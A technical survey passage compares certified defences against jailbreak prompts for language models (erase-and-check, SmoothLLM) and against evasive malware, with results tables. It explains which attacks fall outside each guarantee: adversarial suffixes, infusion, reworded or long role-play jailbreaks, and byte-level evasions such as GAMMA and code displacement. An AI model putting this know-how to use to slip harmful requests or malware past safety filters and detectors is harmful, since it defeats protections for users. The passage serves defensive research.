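In the last row, the added tokens could be any 20 of the 100, and the guarantee requires checking the prompt with exactly those tokens erased. Because the filter can't tell which tokens were added, it has to check every version, which would take more than 20 million years at a million checks per second. Even with d = 3, a 100-token prompt has 166,751 versions. Kumar and colleagues call this setting infusion, and in 2023 they knew of no attack that used it. GCG's suffixes fall in the first row.

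### Detection and false alarms

Kumar and colleagues tried two filters. One is Llama 2, a general language model, instructed to answer "harmful" or "not harmful". The other is DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they fine-tuned on harmful and safe prompts. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a collection of 520 blunt requests for things like hacking tools or bomb instructions.

Llama 2 caught 92% of all 520 prompts, and DistilBERT caught all 120 prompts held out of its training. These are also the certified detection rates. A perfect score on 120 prompts is statistically consistent with a true rate as low as about 97.5%.

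On safe prompts, with suffixes of up to 20 tokens erased, Llama 2 was right 97% of the time and DistilBERT 98%. In the other settings, Llama 2 lost accuracy faster and became slow, so Kumar and colleagues stopped at 12 erased tokens for one block and three for scattered ones. DistilBERT went further:

| Setting | Most tokens erased | Safe prompts labelled safe | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
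| No erasing | 0 | 100% | 0.01–0.02 |
| One block | 10 | 98.3% | 0.28 |
| One block | 30 | 98.3% | 0.30 |
| Scattered tokens | 2 | 100% | 0.32 |
| Scattered tokens | 4 | 100% | 4.59 |
| Scattered tokens | 6 | 99.2% | 28.11 |

Increasing d can add false alarms but never remove them, because the filter checks all the earlier versions plus some new ones and blocks the prompt if any version is flagged. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, 21 checks would block 2% of safe prompts and 1,811 checks would block 84%. In practice, the versions of a prompt overlap heavily, so their errors tend to coincide and the rate grows more slowly.

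The table shows almost no growth from 10 to 30 tokens because the safe prompts average only 14 tokens. A 14-token prompt contains 105 blocks, 95 of them no longer than ten tokens, so raising d from 10 to 30 adds few checks. The running times level off for the same reason. At about three thousandths of a second per check, the 1,811 versions of a 100-token prompt would take around five seconds. These results don't show the false alarm rate for prompts of that length.

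Kumar and colleagues reduced false alarms on odd fragments by training DistilBERT on shortened versions of safe prompts, labelled as safe. They did not train it on shortened harmful prompts, because these may be harmless. They instructed Llama 2 to answer "not harmful" if a request is unclear or incomplete.

Even a perfect filter would leave some false alarms. "Explain how thieves steal passwords so that I can train my staff" is a reasonable request, but erasing the end leaves "Explain how thieves steal passwords", which a strict filter might flag. If it does, the certificate requires erase-and-check to flag every continuation of that shorter prompt by up to d tokens, including those that make the request harmless.

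The tests contain few such cases. ChatGPT wrote the safe prompts, which ask about topics like solar energy or Marie Curie and are easy to distinguish from AdvBench's harmful prompts. As in the malware collections, the two classes come from different sources, so accuracy on safe prompts is probably higher than it would be with real users.

### One alarm against a majority

RS-Del and CERT-ED also classify shortened copies but decide by majority vote. Kumar and colleagues show that a majority vote over the shortened prompts used by erase-and-check would certify fewer added tokens. With d = 20, there are 21 versions of the prompt, including the full one. If the attacker appends eleven tokens, eleven versions still contain at least one of them, and in the worst case the filter passes all eleven, which is a majority. A vote can therefore certify at most ten added tokens, while erase-and-check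 certifies 20.

The vote also works only if the filter flags most shortened versions of the harmful prompt itself. An AdvBench request has about 16 tokens, and few are still recognisable without their last ten.

RS-Del lowers the vote threshold for the malicious label, and erase-and-check lowers it as far as possible, to a single vote. This works because erase-and-check tests every version, while a random sample might miss the only one the filter would flag. The filter also receives the whole original request, whereas CERT-ED at a 90% deletion rate leaves its classifier only about a tenth of the input.

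In return, CERT-ED covers every kind of edit, while erase-and-check gives no guarantee if the attacker replaces even one word of the request, because erasing tokens cannot restore the original word. The guarantee would cover the replacement only if the filter also flagged the request with that word missing. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the original prompt for future work.

Erase-and-check also certifies only the harmful label because, as with malware, attackers rarely want a false alarm. That assumption is convincing when a person types to a chatbot, but less so when an assistant reads emails or web pages, where an outsider could plant a sentence to get someone else's request blocked.

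### Faster versions without a certificate

Checking every version may be too slow, so Kumar and colleagues tested three shortcuts with DistilBERT against GCG suffixes of up to 20 tokens. Checking a random 30% of the shortened versions caught more than 90% of the attacks in under 0.03 seconds per prompt. Repeatedly erasing the token whose removal makes the prompt look most harmful caught over 94% after nine rounds. Using the filter's gradients to choose what to erase caught 76%.

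Checking a random sample of the erased versions detects harmful prompts far more often than the sample includes the original prompt. A 30% sample includes the original only about 30% of the time, so in most cases the filter must have flagged another version, such as one with part of the suffix still attached. GCG's suffixes evidently stop working when they lose a few tokens.

### SmoothLLM and its assumption about the attack

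*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) builds a defence on this fragility without a separate prompt filter. It makes several copies of the prompt and randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each. The language model answers every copy, an automatic judge classifies each answer as harmful or harmless, and SmoothLLM returns an answer that matches the majority classification.

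Without SmoothLLM, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna, an open chat model, and 51% of requests to Llama 2. SmoothLLM reduced both figures to below 1% when it used more than six copies of the prompt and randomly replaced characters in them. It only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4 of PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request in ordinary language. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, SmoothLLM also lowered Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, from 76.7% to 70.3%.

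The guarantee assumes that the attack is k-unstable, which Robey and colleagues define as failing whenever at least k characters of the suffix have changed and working otherwise. Counting then gives the probability of a safe majority. Their average GCG prompt for Llama 2 has 168 characters, 95 of them in the suffix. Changing 10% of the prompt alters 16 characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If k is 8, a copy defeats the attack with probability 0.78, and ten copies give a safe result about 99% of the time.

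This is a weaker kind of guarantee than the certificates for erase-and-check and RS-Del, because it holds only for attacks already known to be fragile, and an attacker can look for suffixes that survive random changes. Robey and colleagues tried one such search, using a differentiable stand-in for their defence, and found the resulting suffixes no stronger than ordinary ones, though this is evidence about only one attack. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) restates the guarantee with the same assumption of fragility.

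Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that it does not hold. The success rate of attacks falls steadily as more characters change but does not reach zero. For GCG on Llama 2, they fit the curve

```
success rate after k changes ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013
```

which gives 4.4% at six changes and levels off at 1.3%. They therefore assume only that an attack succeeds on at most a share ε of the copies with k or more changed suffix characters. In their example, k is 6, ε is 0.05, and the prompt has 240 characters with a 100-character suffix. Changing 24 characters then defeats the attack in at least 93% of copies, and ten copies are more than enough for their target of a 95% chance of a safe result.

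The revised formula still requires ε to hold for the particular suffix used in the attack, but the fitted curve averages over many suffixes. If the average is 4%, every suffix might work on 4% of its copies, and voting would almost always stop the attack. Alternatively, 4% of suffixes might work on nearly every copy, and voting would not stop those. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also note that the fitted values may not carry over to other attacks and models, and that PAIR would need a larger k.

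In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption about the attack. They use random masking instead and fine-tune Llama-3-8B to judge masked prompts. They report that the label withstands an average of about 14.6 changed tokens when each copy keeps 70% of the prompt. This is impossible under the counting argument for ablation, because a single changed token is visible in 70% of the copies.

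If ρ is the share of copies that hide every changed token, their proof requires the winning label to lead by more than 2(1 − ρ), but their theorem and algorithm mistakenly use 1 − 2ρ, which is smaller by 1. With the correct threshold, the method certifies robustness to no changed tokens when copies keep 50% or 70% of the prompt, and to at most one when they keep 30%.

They also compare their method with the two older ones. On Llama-3-8B, GCG succeeded 84.2% of the time without a defence, 12.4% with erase-and-check and 3.5% with SmoothLLM. These figures deserve little weight because the same paper reports two different accuracies for its own method on a general knowledge test at the same setting, 94.1% in one table and 67.9% in another.

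### Requests that the guarantee does not reach

The certificate does not help with harmful requests that the filter misses even without added tokens. With Llama 2 as the filter, these are 8% of AdvBench. The theorem assumes a fixed collection of harmful prompts, but a real attacker can try several wordings, including synonyms, misspellings and translations into another language, and keep one that passes. The certificate then depends entirely on how well the filter recognises the new wording.

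The certificate also doesn't cover long additions. A popular kind of jailbreak wraps a request in a role-play story with hundreds of words before and after it, far more than any d Kumar and colleagues tested. Checking every contiguous stretch of the prompt (80,200 stretches for a 400-token prompt) would cover added text of any length on both sides, but the filter would then block any long document that contained one harmful-looking sentence.

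Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested erase-and-check and SmoothLLM on 100 fluent jailbreaks they had collected, averaging about 400 tokens. They used six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. The average success rate of the jailbreaks was 13.3% without a defence, 13.2% with erase-and-check and 15.2% with SmoothLLM. Erasing 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt from the end made no difference.

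Four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defence, so the averages mostly reflect the other two. With erase-and-check, the success rate on DeepSeek-r1 rose from 0% to 11%. A defence that only blocks prompts cannot cause this, so some of the variation probably comes from randomness in the models' answers or in the automatic judge. The prompts were public and were not designed to defeat these defences.

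None of these results contradicts the theorem, under which the whole defence inherits the filter's strengths and weaknesses. Other work tries to certify the filter itself. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a method for calculating exactly whether a classifier flags every point in a box-shaped region meant to represent harmful content. The study found unflagged points in every configuration tested, across three toxic-text filters built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. These filters therefore lack a guarantee over such regions, but the result does not show how easily an attacker could exploit the gap, because a point in a region may not correspond to any prompt a person could type.

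## Certificates that count features instead of bytes

Many malware detectors classify a program using a fixed list of measurements, called features, such as the functions the program imports, the sizes of its sections and the text strings inside it. EMBER, a widely used list for Windows programs, has 2,381 features. A certificate for such a detector can limit how much the features change instead of how many bytes change. This is useful for malware because an attacker can add thousands of bytes while changing only a few features.

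### Smoothing over EMBER features

Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, combine ablation with random noise. Their base classifier is LightGBM, which adds up the results of many small decision trees. The procedure for one file is:

1. Divide the 2,381 features into groups of about 50.
2. Make 50 copies of the feature list. In each copy, set a random 20% of the groups to zero, then add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 10% of the features in the other groups.
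3. Classify every copy and take the majority label.
4. Compute p, a lower confidence bound on the majority's share, with the Wilson score interval, a standard approximate formula, at 99.9% confidence.
5. If p is above one half, report the certified radius

```
R = 0.3 · Φ⁻¹(p)
```

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area under the curve to its left. The radius is a Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared feature changes. In the paper's example, the classifier labels 90 of 100 copies malicious, which gives p ≈ 0.78 and a radius of 0.23. With 50 copies, the radius is only about 0.30 even if the classifier labels all of them malicious.

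The radius formula comes from a 2019 proof by Cohen and colleagues, which assumes noise in every coordinate of every copy. In the procedure above, a given feature receives noise in only 8% of the copies. It is zero in 20% and unchanged in the other 72%, so the proof does not apply.

A small example shows the formula failing. Suppose the base classifier labels a file benign whenever one feature exceeds 5.005, and a malicious file has the value 5. The 72% of copies with the exact value, the 20% with a zero and about half of the noisy ones vote malicious, about 96% in total. With 48 of 50 votes, the formula gives a radius of 0.23. If the attacker raises the feature to 5.01, the 72% switch to benign and the malicious share falls to about 24%, so a change of 0.01 flips a label that the formula certifies up to 0.23. Decision trees consist of thresholds like this one, so the example is plausible.

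Ablation alone cannot supply the missing proof, because a changed feature stays visible in 80% of the copies.

### What a metamorphic engine changes

Giri and colleagues aim their certificate at metamorphic malware, which rewrites its own code into equivalent instructions. They trained on 26,452 malicious files from VirusShare and benign files from Windows, GitHub and other sources, and held out 20% for testing. They then ran the malicious test files through PyMetaEngine, which rewrites code this way. The table gives the share of malware detected.

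| Malicious test files | Plain LightGBM | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.77% | 99.87% |
| Rewritten by the engine | 99.80% | 99.86% |
| Rewritten, with 10% of feature groups disturbed | 94.77% | 99.86% |
| Rewritten, with 40% of feature groups disturbed | 84.14% | 99.60% |

The paper concludes that metamorphic changes significantly degrade the plain detector, but the second row shows no loss. The losses appear only after the researchers disturb the features directly, with the same kind of ablation and noise that the smoothed detector was trained on. The resulting features may not match those of any working program. A second test, on MalConv, has a similar problem. With 40% of the bytes corrupted, plain MalConv's accuracy fell to 65.54%, but this would not help an attacker, because the detector labelled almost everything malicious and still caught every malicious file.

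Giri and colleagues do not report how many features change when one instruction is rewritten, but this can be estimated. The instructions `xor eax, eax` (31 C0) and `sub eax, eax` (29 C0) both set a register to zero, and swapping one for the other changes one byte. EMBER records the share of the file that each of the 256 byte values takes up, so in a 250,000-byte program the swap changes two of these shares by 0.000004 each. A few other summaries of the bytes, such as the entropy (a measure of randomness) of the code section, also change slightly. The imports, the section sizes and most of the other features stay the same, so the plain detector's input barely changed.

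Appending one byte has a much larger effect on this scale, because EMBER also records the file's length, which would rise by 1, more than three times the largest possible radius. Rescaling the features would change this comparison, but the paper doesn't describe any rescaling. It also doesn't report how far the rewritten programs are from the originals in the units of the radius, only that most have a cosine similarity above 99%. On unscaled features, this similarity depends mainly on the largest numbers, such as the file's timestamp, so two unrelated programs could score as high.

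### Noise only on what the attacker controls

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) uses the same radius formula with noise that fits the proof. The detector is a language model with 8 billion parameters that reads a text description of a network connection and names the type of attack, if any. Li sorts the features of a connection into those an attacker sets directly, such as the destination port and the size of outgoing packets, those an attacker influences indirectly, such as the overall flow rate, and those an attacker cannot control, such as the number of bytes the server returns.

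Every copy receives Gaussian noise on all the directly controllable features and no others. Cohen and colleagues' proof then applies within that smaller set. The certificate covers any change to these features up to the radius, provided all other features stay fixed.

Li fine-tuned two models on noisy examples and compared this method with ordinary smoothing, which adds noise to every feature. The table gives certified accuracy at a radius of 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.25, on 120 to 168 connections per dataset. Each model was trained on the kind of noise used to certify it.

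| Dataset (controllable features) | Model | Noise on controllable features | Noise on all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS-2018 (14 of 25) | LLaMA3 | 76% | 57% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | Qwen3 | 68% | 64% |
| HIKARI-2021 (25 of 82) | LLaMA3 | 82% | 99% |
| HIKARI-2021 | Qwen3 | 100% | 99% |
| RT-IoT2022 (27 of 83) | LLaMA3 | 4% | 67% |
| RT-IoT2022 | Qwen3 | 10% | 60% |

Restricting the noise helped on the first dataset, hurt one model on the second and failed on the third. Training with four noisy copies of each example instead of two raised the restricted method's results to 76% and 69% on RT-IoT2022, compared with 58% and 52% for ordinary smoothing. The paper's largest reported gain, 72 points, comes from a comparison with ordinary smoothing applied to a model trained only on the restricted noise.

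The radius is hard to relate to real traffic. On Li's scale, changing the destination port from 80 to 443 moves a feature by about 0.006, while switching one TCP flag (a yes-or-no marker in a packet header) moves one by 1. With 200 copies and this noise level, no radius can exceed 0.456, so the certificate never covers an attacker who switches a flag. Li calls the certificate conservative for flags because an attacker within the radius cannot switch one, but a real attacker has no reason to stay within the radius. An attacker who sends extra packets can also change the flow rate, which the theorem assumes is fixed.

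### Detectors whose score can only rise

An older approach uses monotonic classifiers to certify robustness without a radius. A classifier is monotonic if raising any feature never lowers its malicious score. If an attacker can only raise features, for instance by adding imports to a program, no amount of added content can turn a malicious label into a benign one.

The drawback of a monotonic detector is that it cannot count any feature as evidence that a file is benign. A backup tool and a piece of ransomware may both list files and encrypt them. An ordinary detector can learn that help pages and an installer suggest the backup tool, but a monotonic one cannot, because the ransomware's author could add them too. Incer and colleagues built a monotonic detector for Windows programs in 2018. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that it caught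 62% of malware in a test over time on more than 1.1 million programs, and that the constraint lowered detection by 13%.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, reduce this drawback for Android apps. Their detector, MalSets, turns each string extracted from an app, such as the name of a permission, into 200 numbers. It keeps the largest value in each of the 200 positions and sums these values with weights that cannot be negative. An added string can raise these values but never lower them, so the score never falls. MalConv also uses max pooling, but its final layer can have negative weights, so added content can lower its score.

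Herzog and colleagues trained on apps from 2021 and tested on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, with 400 newly labelled apps a month for retraining. MalSets had an F1 score of 0.384, compared with 0.481 for the same design without the monotonic constraint. Monotonic decision trees scored 0.239 and ordinary trees 0.381. One reason the constraint lowered MalSets' score less than the trees' is that MalSets reads every string, while the older detectors use a fixed list of 10,000. With that list, 32% of the malware had no feature that would let a monotonic detector score it above some benign app. Using all strings reduced this to 3%.

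In attacks that inserted up to 100 fragments of benign code, an attacker who knew the model evaded the unconstrained version 96.5% of the time but never evaded MalSets. When the monthly retraining also included the altered apps, the unconstrained version's F1 score fell to between 0.30 and 0.37, below that of MalSets. The guarantee does not cover attacks that remove or disguise malicious features.

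### ERDALT and robustness by design

Adding content to a Windows program lowers many of its features. Appending zeros, for example, reduces the share of every other byte value. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) therefore uses 40 hand-picked features that an attacker without the source code should be unable to lower, such as the number of sections and of imported functions. A monotonic classifier on these features is certified against any sequence of changes, whatever its size, that does not lower them. The assumption that attackers cannot lower them is open to doubt. Packers, which compress a program and unpack it in memory, need no source code and can hide most of its imports.

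Gimenez and colleagues also prove a converse, that any robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic classifier on suitably processed features. The processing may just rank files by the robust detector's own score, so the result gives no method for finding such a detector.

ERDALT, their second system, tries to learn the processing from examples of attacks. For example, an attacker might replace calls to the Windows function CreateFile with calls to an equivalent function. Each replacement lowers the first function's count by one and raises the second's by one, so the sum of the two counts stays the same. ERDALT's first layer learns combinations like this sum, and a monotonic network classifies the result. Because the first layer is linear, the effects of successive changes add up, so if no single change gives a negative output, no sequence of changes does either.

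The proof requires a finite list, known during training, of every possible effect on the features. ERDALT learned from 1,033 adversarial examples, and its training penalises negative outputs without ruling them out, so Gimenez and colleagues call it empirically robust, not certified. A finite list is also unrealistic for features that measure proportions of a file, since the same added string changes them more in a small program than in a large one.

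They ran eight attacks on 200 malicious programs, with 60 seconds for each attack. The table gives the share of programs that no attack disguised and the AUC, the probability that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one.

| Detector | Features | AUC | Withstood all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosted trees | EMBER | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | EMBER | 92.7% | 73.5% |
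| Ordinary boosted trees | 40 chosen by hand | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| Monotonic boosted trees | 40 chosen by hand | 76.2% | 100% |
| Ordinary network | EMBER | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| ERDALT | EMBER | 93.0% | 96.0% |

Only the fourth row has a certificate, and it has the lowest AUC by far. Monotonicity on EMBER features did not help, because the attacks can lower those features. Ordinary trees on the 40 features resisted the attacks almost as well as the certified version, so most of the protection came from the choice of features.

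### Insertions and deletions in a PDF

Monotonic classifiers do not protect against deletion. Chen and colleagues certify PDF malware detectors against both insertion and deletion. A PDF file is a tree of objects. Directly under its root are subtrees such as /Pages, which holds the content, and /OpenAction, which can run a script when the file opens. The detector uses 3,514 yes-or-no features, each recording whether a particular path exists in the tree. The distance between two files is the number of subtrees under the root that differ, out of 42 possible.

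To certify a file against any insertion into one subtree, the method replaces each absent feature in that subtree with the range from 0 to 1, then calculates how far the network's output could move over all these ranges. If the network still labels the file malicious in the worst case, the file is certified, without sampling or voting. For /Pages, a single calculation covers up to 2^1,195 combinations of features. Repeating it for all 42 subtrees covers an insertion into any one of them. Training uses the same calculation, so that the network learns to keep the malicious label in the worst case.

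The table gives the false alarm rate and the share of about 3,400 malicious test files that each classifier was certain to label correctly.

| Classifier | False alarms | One subtree deleted | Two deleted | Insertion into one | Insertion into all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 90.3% | 49.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Monotonic trees | 1.78% | 7.7% | 0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Trained on one deletion or one insertion | 0.56% | 99.7% | 85.3% | 91.9% | 0% |
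| Also trained on unlimited insertion | 1.89% | 99.0% | 58.6% | 99.0% | 89.0% |

Certifying unlimited insertion produces about as many false alarms as monotonicity does, but the last network also withstands most deletions. The low figures for monotonic trees overstate their weakness, because many deletions remove the exploit and leave a harmless file. Still, an attack that moved the exploit to another place in the file's tree and deleted other content evaded the monotonic trees on every file, changing at most ten features.

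### One file, two incompatible distances

The same malicious PDF shows why a radius in one unit says nothing about the other:

| Change | Bytes changed | Features changed | Subtrees changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthen the text on an existing page | 1,000,000 | 0 | at most 1 |
| Insert new pages with new kinds of objects | any number | up to 1,195 | 1 |
| Insert metadata | any number | up to 4 | 1 |
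| Overwrite the digit that identifies the root object | 1 | potentially most of them | potentially all |

The paths in the tree do not depend on how much text a page contains, so the million-byte change leaves every feature as it was. The one-byte change points the detector to a different root, which can replace the whole tree. A certificate for one subtree therefore covers the million-byte change but can miss the one-byte change. RS-Del's typical radius of 137 bytes would cover the one-byte change, even though the altered file may not open, but would not cover the million-byte change.

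## Evasion attacks compared with the certified budgets

Published attacks on byte-level malware detectors change between 17 and more than two million bytes of a program. In 2023, Huang and colleagues ran five such attacks on 500 malicious Sleipnir2 programs and measured the edit distance between each program and its altered version. The table gives the median distances. For longer headers, it gives the range of sizes that Gibert and colleagues tested in 2024, and the last row is an estimate.

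| Attack family | Where the bytes change | Bytes changed | Certificates that can cover it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header fields | Section names, checksum and similar fields | 17 | RS-Del at 97% deletion or more, DRSM, aligned chunks |
| DOS header | Header bytes that Windows ignores | 58 | RS-Del at 99% deletion or more, DRSM, aligned chunks |
| Padding and slack space | End of the file and gaps between sections | 34.7 KB | Aligned chunks, sometimes DRSM |
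| Longer header | New bytes between the headers and the first section | 1 to 4 KB | Aligned chunks |
| Code displacement | Pieces throughout the code, plus a new section | 17.2 KB | Rarely any |
| Instruction replacement | Single instructions throughout the code | Not measured | RS-Del or aligned chunks, if the changes are few |
| Injected benign sections (GAMMA) | New sections at the end, plus the section table | 2.10 MB | None for a typical program |
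| Packing and recompilation | Nearly everything | Close to the length of the file | None |

The 58 bytes in the second row are the 64-byte DOS header minus the six bytes that modern Windows needs. Keane Lucas and colleagues introduced code displacement and instruction replacement in 2021. Both change a program's machine code without changing its behaviour. Code displacement moves pieces of code elsewhere, and instruction replacement swaps instructions for equivalent ones.

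The last column lists the proofs that can apply to a change of that size and shape. A proof applies to a particular file only if the vote on that file is also one-sided enough. The medians may be larger than an attacker needs, because Huang and colleagues put no limit on the number of bytes changed and their attacks do not look for the smallest change that works.

### How an attack falls outside a certificate

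Most of these attacks change too many bytes for RS-Del to certify against them. RS-Del's typical certified radius is 137 bytes at a deletion rate of 99.5%. Displacement changes about 125 times as many bytes, slack filling 250 times as many and GAMMA 15,000 times as many. A higher deletion rate cannot close these gaps because too little of the program would remain. For a 250 KB program, even with a unanimous vote, certifying displacement's 17,200 edits would require deleting all but about ten bytes of each copy. For GAMMA's 2.1 million edits, about 92% of the copies would be empty.

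Chunk voting tolerates large changes if they are confined to a few chunks, but not if they are scattered across many. Suppose displacement overwrites 8,600 bytes of a 250 KB program in 50-byte pieces. The 172 pieces could fall in 172 different 512-byte chunks. If 400 of the program's 500 chunks vote malicious, the label is certified against changes to 150 chunks, so the certificate doesn't cover this attack. The same 8,600 bytes in one block would touch at most 18 chunks, which is within the certified limit.

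Whether a proof covers an attack also depends on the kind of edit. DRSM's proof does not cover a few hundred bytes inserted after the headers, and the proof for aligned chunks does not cover bytes inserted in the middle of a section, even though both changes are small and in one place.

Some malicious files need no attack because the detector already misses them. The percentages that Huang and colleagues report imply that plain MalConv detected 494 of the 500 Sleipnir2 programs before any attack and RS-Del detected 483. With the attack on header fields, three more programs evaded MalConv and no more evaded RS-Del. Smoothing therefore added eleven misses before the attack and prevented three evasions during it. Detectors can also make many more errors on programs newer than their training data, even without an attacker, as in the tests by Ponte and colleagues.

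### Attacks on RS-Del

Huang and colleagues count six attacks because they ran displacement in two versions. The white-box attacker knows the whole detector and can use its gradients, while the black-box attacker sees only the detector's scores. Each attack had five attempts per file, with up to 200 rounds of optimisation, and succeeded if any attempt changed the file's label from malicious to benign. RS-Del used a deletion rate of 97%, and only 100 copies per decision to limit the computation the attacks needed.

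RS-Del's vote over copies of a file has no gradient, so the researchers had to adapt the white-box attacks. They averaged the network's scores over the copies instead of counting votes. They also applied the deletions after the network's first layer had turned the bytes into vectors, so that gradients could reach every byte of the file. In a second test, they altered files to evade plain MalConv and then ran RS-Del on those files.

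The table shows the share of detected programs that each attack disguised. The first figure in each cell is for Sleipnir2 and the second for 100 programs from VTFeed.

| Attack | Access | MalConv | RS-Del, attacked directly | RS-Del, files made against MalConv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | white-box | 73.8% / 94.1% | 56.7% / 74.5% | 0.4% / 0% |
| Slack space | white-box | 57.9% / 96.0% | 85.3% / 43.9% | 2.9% / 1.0% |
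| DOS header | black-box | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Header fields | black-box | 0.6% / 1.0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Displacement | black-box | 0.8% / 10.9% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| GAMMA | black-box | 99.2% / 76.2% | 54.1% / 100% | 99.6% / 100% |

Huang and colleagues report that four of the six attacks had their lowest success rate against RS-Del. One of those four results is a tie at zero, and two of the other attacks fooled MalConv on only three or four Sleipnir2 programs. RS-Del's substantial gain is against white-box displacement, whose success rate fell by 17 points on Sleipnir2 and 20 on VTFeed, though the attack still disguised more than half of the programs.

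The success of the slack-space attack against RS-Del depended heavily on adapting the attack. Files made against MalConv evaded RS-Del on about 3% of the Sleipnir2 programs, which would make RS-Del look almost immune. With adapted gradients, the attack succeeded on 85%, compared with 58% against MalConv. On VTFeed, the adapted attack succeeded less often against RS-Del than against MalConv, and the paper does not explain why this comparison differs between the two datasets.

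GAMMA shows the reverse pattern. On Sleipnir2, attacking RS-Del directly fooled it on 54% of programs, while files made against MalConv fooled it on 99.6%. The direct attack's search therefore missed altered files that would have fooled RS-Del. An attacker with both options would use the files made against MalConv, so RS-Del gave almost no protection against GAMMA on either dataset.

Adding so much content works because the benign bytes then outnumber the program's own in each reduced copy. With about 2 MB added to a 250 KB program, they make up nearly nine tenths of each copy. Huang and colleagues compare this to the old trick of padding spam with ordinary words.

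None of these results contradicts a certificate. At a deletion rate of 97%, RS-Del can certify at most 22 edits. Of the attacks in the table, only the one on header fields typically makes that few edits. Huang and colleagues write that both header attacks "tend to fall within our certifications". That is true at deletion rates of 99% and above, but not for the detector they attacked.

Only the two header attacks are small enough for RS-Del's certificates, and both were nearly harmless to MalConv in these tests. However, Huang and colleagues ran only the black-box versions. Saha and colleagues used gradients to rewrite the DOS header and fooled their own MalConv on 49.5% of programs, so a certificate against header edits is still useful. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, RS-Del can rule out such an attack for most files, since it certified 91% of its test files against 128 edits.

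### Attacks on DRSM

Saha and colleagues attacked each detector with 200 malicious programs that it had labelled correctly. They sorted nine attacks by how closely each fitted their assumption that the attacker makes one contiguous change. The table gives the success rates for the main attacks. The attacker had white-box access in all of these except GAMMA, where they saw only the final label.

| Attack | MalConv | DRSM-4 | DRSM-8 | DRSM-12 | DRSM-24 |
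|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 KB appended | 82.5% | 10.0% | 7.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Up to 10 KB in slack space | 79.5% | 22.5% | 25.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| DOS header rewritten | 49.5% | 41.5% | 41.5% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| DOS header lengthened | 98.0% | 72.0% | 78.0% | 12.5% | 1.0% |
| Displacement, 1% of file size | 89.5% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 12.5% | 1.0% |
| Instruction replacement | 18.0% | 9.5% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 1.0% |
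| GAMMA | 24.0% | 4.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

DRSM did better than plain MalConv against every attack in the table, including displacement and instruction replacement, which its proof does not cover. Saha and colleagues suggest that bytes optimised together lose much of their effect when they end up in different chunks.

Rewriting the DOS header changes at most 58 bytes, all in the first chunk, and fits the proof's assumptions exactly, yet it fooled DRSM-8 on 41.5% of programs, probably because many of the files were short. DRSM leaves empty chunks out of the vote, so a program shorter than 256 KB has only one vote in DRSM-8, and an attack that fools the single MalConv network casting it changes the result. A program with two malicious votes would keep its label, because changing one vote gives a tie.

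For DRSM-16 and above, nearly all the white-box success rates are exactly 1%, or two programs out of 200. More chunks clearly help, but the versions with the most chunks also make the most mistakes on unmodified files, and DRSM-24 mislabelled 9.8% of them. The results do not separate false alarms from missed malware. If all the mistakes were false alarms, DRSM-24 would flag almost a fifth of benign programs, and a detector that flags files readily is hard to evade. A fair comparison would first set every detector to the same false alarm rate.

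The same experiments included a version of MalConv with no negative weights in its final layer, an earlier attempt to stop added content from lowering the malicious score. Appending 10 KB fooled it on only 23.5% of programs, but GAMMA fooled it on 45.5%, almost twice the rate for ordinary MalConv. Gibert and colleagues point to a known flaw in such networks when they end in a softmax layer, which computes a score for each class. Added content can raise the benign score as well as the malicious one, so restricting the weights does not make the detector monotonic.

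GAMMA's success rate against ordinary MalConv was 24% in Saha and colleagues' tests and 76% to 99% in Huang and colleagues' tests. The two groups used different networks and files. Saha and colleagues also ran GAMMA for 20 rounds using only the detector's labels, while Huang and colleagues ran it for 200 rounds using the detector's scores. A low success rate against a defended detector is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the same attack often succeeds against the undefended one.

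### Ten thousand added bytes and a disputed deletion rate

Gibert and colleagues compared three defences with plain MalConv on 500 malicious programs from BODMAS. Their attacks used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly mutates a small population of altered files and keeps the best, so the attacker needed only the detector's score. The table gives the detection rates with MalConv as the base classifier, and the certified accuracies for the aligned chunks are in brackets.

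| Attack | Plain MalConv | Random masking | Random deletion | Aligned chunks of 512 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 97.6% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| 10,000 bytes in slack space and at the end | 85.0% | 90.0% | 73.8% | 95.8% (95.4%) |
| 4,096 bytes after the headers | 35.6% | 49.2% | 77.2% | 96.6% (96.6%) |
| Ten benign sections (GAMMA) | 26.2% | 24.2% | 91.8% | 96.2% (93.4%) |
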